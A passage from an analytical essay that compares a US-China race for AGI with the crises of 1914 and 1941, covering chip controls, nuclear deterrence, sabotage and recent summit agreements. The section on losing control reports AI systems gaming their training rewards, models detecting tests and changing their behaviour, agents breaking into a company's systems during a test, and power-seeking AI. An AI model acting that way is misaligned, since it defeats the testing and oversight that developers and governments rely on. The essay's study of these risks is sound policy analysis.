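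Mazarr's alternative to MAIM would combine formal promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI projects with better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection against attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster, whoever gets AGI first. They propose making the AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare capacity, so that destroying a few centres would not stop a programme.

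These measures would reduce what an attacker could gain, but some could be risky until complete, as the Allied build-up in the Pacific was in 1941. If a rival's data centres would be out of reach in two years, a frightened government might see those two years as its chance to attack. A rival could also mistake investment meant to avoid falling behind for an attempt to get ahead. Defences against AI-enabled weapons would be safer, because they would make a rival's success easier to tolerate without threatening to prevent it.

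### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

The United States could also try to persuade China that it would not misuse a monopoly on AGI, a policy Patell and Guest call restraint. It would have to show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it easily could. Patell and Guest recommend considering the policy for America's own sake, because a war with a country as strong as China would be extremely damaging even if America won.

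The main obstacle is a severe form of the commitment problem, called the power-shift problem. Suppose the rising state in the two-state example promises an equal split, worth 5 to each side. Once it is stronger it can take 8, so it will keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 3. If AGI left the other state unable to resist, the rising state could take all 10, and the penalty would have to exceed 5. If AGI also made the economy ten times larger, the penalty would have to exceed 50. A penalty that looks heavy now might therefore do very little to deter the rising state later.

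Governments and their aims can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. Even a sincere American promise would be doubtful, because a different president might take office, or the same president might become more ambitious once domination was possible. Nobody has ever held that much power, so an official's past behaviour is poor evidence of how they would use it.

Public promises would not work well in an AGI race, though governments often use them to be more believable, since breaking them would damage their reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States seemed to gain by it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. An aggressive government could therefore make the same promise as a peaceful one and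 wait until it had that advantage.

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make domination difficult or impossible. They discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. A written rule would be a weak safeguard by itself, since a government could change it much faster than Russia could have built a railway. Hardware limits would be harder to reverse, but China would need some way to inspect them. Patell and Guest think many such measures together, with some technical breakthroughs, might be enough.

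### Are chip controls like the oil embargo?

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has changed the rules several times since. In 2025 it stopped Nvidia selling a chip designed for the Chinese market, then allowed sales again within months. It tightened the restrictions again just before Trump met Xi Jinping on 19 November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

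Like the oil embargo, the controls deny a rival something it needs to compete and cannot easily make for itself, and they may make that rival more afraid of decline. But unlike the oil a warship burns, a chip can keep working for years. If sales stopped completely, China would still have every data centre it had already built.

The controls therefore work more like the American shipbuilding programme than the embargo. If China had half as much computing power as the United States and could not add to it, while the American total doubled every year, China would have a quarter as much after one year and an eighth after two, even though all its chips still worked. Japan's navy tolerated a similar decline until the embargo cut off Japan's oil.

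China also has more substitutes than Japan had. Chinese companies such as Huawei design their own AI chips, though these are less advanced. Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, buy smuggled chips, or find ways to train models with less computing. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China can also retaliate, because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that American industry needs. Japan had no comparable leverage over the United States in 1941.

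Taiwan, which China claims, is the nearest equivalent to the Dutch oil fields, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. But Taiwan's factories would be much harder to use after an invasion than an oil field, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. An invasion would be more likely to deprive the United States of chips than to give China a supply. That might appeal to a Chinese government that was falling behind, but it would also severely damage China's economy.

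In one respect, the chip controls leave less room for a bargain than the 1941 embargo did. Japan could have offered to withdraw its troops, but China has no obvious concession to offer, because the United States restricts chips largely to preserve its lead in AI. The controls are still a poor match for the embargo as a cause of war, because they would not leave China unable to fight after a certain date.

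### What the United States and China have agreed

In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little more followed until May 2026, when Xi and Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start talks on AI. At their Washington summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The American government calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

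In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). In Shenzhen nine days later, Trump and Xi agreed on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. According to Bessent, they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff also reports him saying that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

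The incident channel could help prevent a war by mistake. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, the first country's government could explain that it had not ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. Disclosure would also be awkward if an incident revealed how advanced a system was.

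The channel would do much less to reduce the risk of a preventive war, since none of the announced measures limits how far ahead either country can get. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, suggested in May that keeping chip exports out of the AI talks might improve the atmosphere. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he told the other leaders that the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

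## Where the comparison with AGI fails

Trump and Xi have left the United States and China free to race for AGI. The risk of a race ending in preventive war depends partly on how closely it resembles the rivalries of 1914 and 1941. It differs from them in at least seven ways, some of which affect the leading state and its follower differently.

| | 1914 and 1941 | AGI | Effect on the danger of war |
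|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Leaders could hope for a short war or a negotiated peace | Both likely rivals have nuclear weapons | Much lower, unless a government expects to lose its deterrent |
| Measurement | Soldiers, railway lines, oil and tonnage | Imprecise tests and no agreed threshold | Lower in quiet times, higher in a crisis |
| Permanence | The declining state could not copy its rival's strength | Followers can copy and steal, but AI-driven research might widen a lead | Lower for the follower, perhaps higher for the leader |
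| Means | Invasion and naval attack | Sabotage as well as bombing, against a programme that could recover | Lower for a large war, higher for small attacks |
| Belief | Most leaders shared a forecast | Governments and experts disagree | Lower now, but opinion could change suddenly |
| Control | New ships and armies would obey the state that built them | The winner might lose control of its AI | Could go either way |
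| Builders | Governments ordered the ships and railways | Private companies build the leading American systems | Probably somewhat higher |

### Nuclear weapons and the cost of war

Germany lost the First World War with its cities almost undamaged. Its enemies could not have destroyed them without first defeating its army. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1966 that nuclear weapons had removed that step, since a country can now lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities. Fearon applied the point to AI in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), an essay in RAND's collection on the AGI race.

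One of Fearon's examples is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 2 per cent of China's and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon concludes that even if AGI made one country enormously richer than a nuclear-armed rival, the richer country could not safely conquer the other. He compares conflicts between major powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which the bids are levels of risk. A weaker state can win by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war than its rival will, and a government usually cares more about its own survival than its rival cares about overthrowing it.

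To escape this, a state with AGI would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could do either reliably. The attacker would need to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. If the rival had 100 separately hidden warheads and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each warhead, the attack would fail about one time in ten, and a single surviving warhead could destroy a city. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so the attacker would not know which figure was closer to the truth. The rival could also make the task harder by adding decoys.

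A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because a frightened government could deliver its bombs in other ways. Fearon suggests that it could smuggle them into the enemy's country or hide them on the seabed. Russia seems to have worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defence. Governments can also disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks. Fearon says he has no answer if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, but he thinks a country in that position would have more urgent problems.

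Nuclear weapons protect a country's vital interests better than its lesser ones. Fearon accepts, for example, that AI-guided targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he expects better surveillance to favour defenders overall, because attackers still have to cross open ground, which Foch left out of his arithmetic.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They cite an analogy in which people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The objection is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but a government can't use it to judge whether its weapons are safe.

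They also reply that even if nobody could carry out a disarming strike, fear of one might make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon largely agrees. He considers a premeditated nuclear attack unlikely, but worries about two frightened governments in an intense crisis, and about the arms racing that might follow if AI made existing nuclear forces look vulnerable. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than what it can really do.

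Fear of losing a nuclear deterrent is a fear of a closing window. A government that expected a rival's AGI to make its nuclear weapons useless in two years could threaten to use them now unless the rival stopped work. Carrying out the threat would be close to suicide while the rival's weapons also worked, so a standoff like the Cuban missile crisis is more likely than an attack. But Japan's leaders chose a war they expected to lose if it went on for long, because they thought peace would ruin them too. Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest reason to expect peace as long as both governments trust their own deterrent, but a government that lost that trust could do far more damage than Germany could in 1914.

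### What a rival can measure

Moltke could tell the chancellor roughly how much faster Russia would deploy its army by 1917, but a Chinese or American official could not make a comparable estimate about AGI because, as Kreps explains, most of the progress lies in data, unpublished code and private computer clusters. Experts at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that standard test scores were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research, work alone for long periods or change military outcomes. These questions are closer to what a government fears, but they are even harder to answer from abroad.

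Without an agreed threshold, it is easier to put off a decision. The IAPS paper on sabotage points out that a leading state could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Japanese officials who wanted war could use the size of the oil reserve to name a month by which Japan had to act. In an AGI race, officials who wanted to wait could nearly always argue that there was more time.

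The same uncertainty also helps officials who want to act. In the earlier two-state example, the declining state attacked if it thought the shift in power was more than one-third likely. Suppose five agencies put the probability at 5, 10, 15, 25 and 70 per cent. A leader who relied on the average, 25 per cent, would wait, but one who trusted the most alarmed agency would attack. The other four agencies could not prove that agency wrong by counting ships or soldiers.

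This is why Kreps wants to shorten the ambiguous period before AGI. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, but these only partly support her, because the United States did not start a preventive war in any of them. They suggest that uncertainty is more likely to cause confrontations than a deliberate war.

Even if a rival could measure an AI's capabilities well, it would still have to estimate how well the AI's owner could use them. German generals had a similar problem, since they could count Russian soldiers but had to guess how well those soldiers would fight. CNAS stresses that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and that this might prove unworkable or too expensive.

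A state watching a rival develop AI would also have to guess what the AI was for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND collection, argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors could tell them apart only by seeing a country's commercial and military secrets. Russia's railways also had both uses, but a map showed which lines ran towards the German frontier.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks governments could learn a good deal by tracking chips, because each chip can do only so many calculations per second and few companies make the best ones. Governments could account for how companies used most of the world's advanced computing power and try to keep the unexplained remainder small. He considers this feasible for the most advanced systems but not for every use of AI. He also notes that earlier arms control agreements took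 years to negotiate and put into practice, and a fast race might not leave enough time.

### Would a lead last?

A country that is behind in AI can study published methods, train similar models and try to steal its rival's. Germany had no comparable way to match Russia's population before 1914, and Japan had none to match American shipyards before 1941.

China, the follower in AI, does not seem far behind at present. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told a congressional committee that China's best models trail American ones by "several months or more", with a clear American lead on most tests. This estimate is a fairly weak measure of the gap, because outsiders can test only the systems they can use, and a company may have a better one it has not released. But the estimated gap is much shorter than the years Japan would have needed to match the American fleet, if it could have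 done so at all.

Espionage may keep the gap between the leader and its rivals short. Brundage cites research that found the leading AI companies were years away from protecting themselves against skilled government hackers. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones close together, and think any leader would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last. Rendall and colleagues add that better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

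A stolen model is less useful to a country with fewer chips. If the United States had five times as much computing power as China, it could run about five times as many copies of the same model and do that much more work. American rules announced on 16 November 2026 restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rules may make it harder for Chinese companies to close this gap by renting computing power abroad.

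The main reason to think a lead could last is the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Suppose the follower is six months behind when the leader's systems start doing research ten times as fast as people can. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made five years of progress at the old rate. The follower then speeds up too and remains six months behind, but its systems are far weaker than the leader's. This gap in capability would narrow if the leader ran short of chips, experiments or ideas.

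Rendall and colleagues think that AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this process. They cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade, which also implies a tenfold increase in speed. But new ideas don't change the balance of power until factories turn them into weapons and armies put those weapons to use. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need production lines and thousands of small decisions before a military could use it. New weapons take years to build, as the American fleet ordered in 1940 did, so a six-month lead in AI could end before the leader had produced any. Cyberattacks are an exception, because a government could use new software almost at once.

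If leads are short, the state that is behind has good reason to wait. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because it could copy the technology and then put it to better use. An attack on American laboratories would destroy what China hoped to copy. Neither Germany nor Japan could profit from a rival's growth in this way. But a short lead might make the leading state more tempted to attack.

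The evidence so far suggests that leads in AI are short, but it comes from a period in which people have still directed most AI research. We can infer little from it about what would happen if people stopped directing that research, which is the case that most worries those who expect a decisive advantage.

### Could an attack stop a programme?

Mueller lists many possible targets for an attacker: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and people ranging from researchers to investors. The defender cannot easily protect them all, but the attacker might have to hit a great many to do lasting harm. Mueller thinks crippling American AI by force would take much more than a few small strikes. The IAPS paper finds that computing power is still concentrated enough to be relatively easy to sabotage, though companies could move it underground or train a model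 across many sites.

A programme could also survive the loss of its buildings. A trained model is a file, and its owner can store copies elsewhere. Researchers would still know how they built it, as Iraqi scientists kept their knowledge after Israel bombed Osirak. Chips would be harder to replace, so destroying data centres would probably delay a programme by months or years without ending it.

In an AI race, an attacker might only need to delay its rival. A follower six months behind could draw level by setting the leader back six months. Japan had no comparable way to slow American shipbuilding. A partial success would therefore be worth more than it was to Japan, which makes limited attacks more tempting.

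The IAPS paper ranks the possible attacks by severity. Cyberattacks on training runs are the least severe, followed by anonymous sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables. Assassinations of researchers and missile strikes rank higher, and nuclear explosions high above the United States, meant to burn out electronics over a wide area, are the most severe. An attacker might not need to do any damage. If China merely claimed to have hidden malicious code in an American model, the United States might hesitate to trust that model with military work.

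German leaders in 1914 had few options between waiting and a continental war. A government that could use sabotage would have less reason to start a large war, and its first small attacks could show that it was serious while leaving time for a settlement. But Mueller considers small, deniable attacks the hardest to deter, because the attacker may expect to escape blame or punishment. A small conflict can also grow into a large one, and a government might mistake an accident for sabotage. Fearon points out that when a military system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy caused the failure, and the same would be true of a data centre that caught fire at a tense moment.

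In his IAPS paper, Oscar Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay the American programme by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that China delays the programme and the United States backs down. They also give about a 17 per cent chance of a much more dangerous outcome, in which China delays the programme and the United States refuses to back down.

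These are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney notes that the steps affect each other, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected strong retaliation. They still help show where a war might start. Sabotage could begin with little risk of general war, but the victim's response would be much harder to predict.

### Governments that do not share a forecast

German and Japanese officials argued about dates, but few doubted that their country was losing ground. Experts on AGI disagree by decades about when it will arrive. In the RAND collection alone, Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Vaynman and Volpe expected AGI in the early to mid-2030s, Mueller not before the 2030s, and Kreps only after another 15 to 30 years. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated a 50%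 chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have since moved much earlier.

Observers also disagree about what the Chinese government wants. Chan says its goal is to spread AI through industry, health care and government, not to reach AGI. SCSP (2025), an American technology and security think tank, argued that the United States had better models but that the Chinese Communist Party's system was more organised to pursue AGI. CNAS describes China's approach as a messy mixture that is still developing, which may be the safest conclusion. Official programmes support Chan's view, but they would not reveal a secret AGI project.

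Rendall and colleagues find that China does not appear to be racing, at least in public. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of this history, reporting that the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022 included Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford, and that concern about AGI grew in the Biden administration after ChatGPT's release.

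President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his government has loosened some chip controls, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not raced consistently either.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' accounts of their September agreement. The accounts are nearly identical, except that Washington uses Trump's term where Beijing writes "AI". Neither defines a level of capability that would alarm both sides.

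For now, this disagreement probably makes war less likely, but opinion can change quickly, as German opinion of Russia did before 1914. The IAPS paper notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, the Chinese government might recognise the danger late and have little time to think. In Predd and colleagues' exercises, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI.

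Mueller advises a leading government not to exaggerate the military value of AGI when its rival already feels insecure. He admits that governments have relatively little influence over such claims, because companies attract investment by predicting enormous changes.

### An AI that nobody controls

AGI could act against the country that built it. Japan's government could not fully control its own army in 1941, but nobody thought that new American carriers might turn on the United States. Developers train AI systems with rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. They add that advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes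 good test results less reassuring.

Researchers disagree about how likely a serious loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review that found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would increase the danger by leaving less time for safety research and making it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

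A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both countries will race even if they think the technology is unsafe. A disaster would harm everyone, but only the winner would gain supremacy, so each government would rather take the risk than let the other win.

Whether a country gains by breaking an agreement not to build AGI depends on the risk of losing control of it. Suppose that being the only country with AGI is worth 10, the agreement is worth 5 to each side, and losing the race or losing control is worth 0. A country that expects its rival to race will race too, since holding back brings it nothing. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 10 times the chance of keeping control. With a 20 per cent risk of losing control, racing is worth 8, which is more than the agreement, so the country is tempted to cheat. With a 60 per cent risk, racing is worth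 only 4, so the country does better to hold back too.

So the commentary is right if the risk is modest. If both governments thought the risk was high, each would keep an agreement as long as it trusted the other to do so, and inspections could help build that trust. The threshold would be lower if leaders considered losing control much worse than losing the race. If they valued losing control at −10, they would keep an agreement whenever the risk was above 25 per cent.

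The danger of AGI could also give a government an excuse to back down. The IAPS paper suggests that the United States could give in to Chinese threats while saying that it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns. Sazonov had no such excuse to abandon Serbia in 1914. The American and Chinese governments already talk about the problem in similar terms. Global Times reported that Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control. Bessent had spoken of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

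In 1914, the rulers of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia all had reason to fear revolution, but they went to war anyway. Avoiding war would at least have reduced that danger, whereas two countries that avoided war but kept racing to build AI could still lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail, because it would make whoever finished first more likely to know how to control the AI.

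### Private companies as builders

The Russian government decided which strategic railways to build, and Congress authorised the American fleet. In the United States, private companies now decide when to train and release the most advanced AI, and their plans can differ from the government's. Kreps worries that this makes it harder for governments to signal their intentions, and that a company's mistake could cause a crisis no government planned.

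Competition among American companies also makes American promises harder to keep, because a president who agreed with China to slow down would need several rival companies to comply. Brundage reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. The companies, like the two countries, therefore can't rely on their competitors' restraint.

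Private ownership of AGI might reassure China somewhat because, Mueller suggests, Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control and use AGI built by a private laboratory. But they could hardly count on this, because the American government would probably take a larger role as the technology became more powerful, especially after an attack.

AI companies, like the German General Staff, stand to gain from alarming forecasts. Rendall and colleagues suggest that technology companies may be exaggerating Chinese ambitions to avoid regulation and win support. But the General Staff was asking for soldiers, while AI companies are building the technology that China is supposed to fear, so their warnings about China could help create the race they describe.

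In their essay in the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe see a possible advantage in having so few builders of advanced AI. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. Companies might join to get government contracts and access to valuable markets. The arrangement could help each country judge what the other was doing with AI, but it would not stop either from gaining a large lead. A government that wanted to hide a military project would also have little reason to identify it as military.
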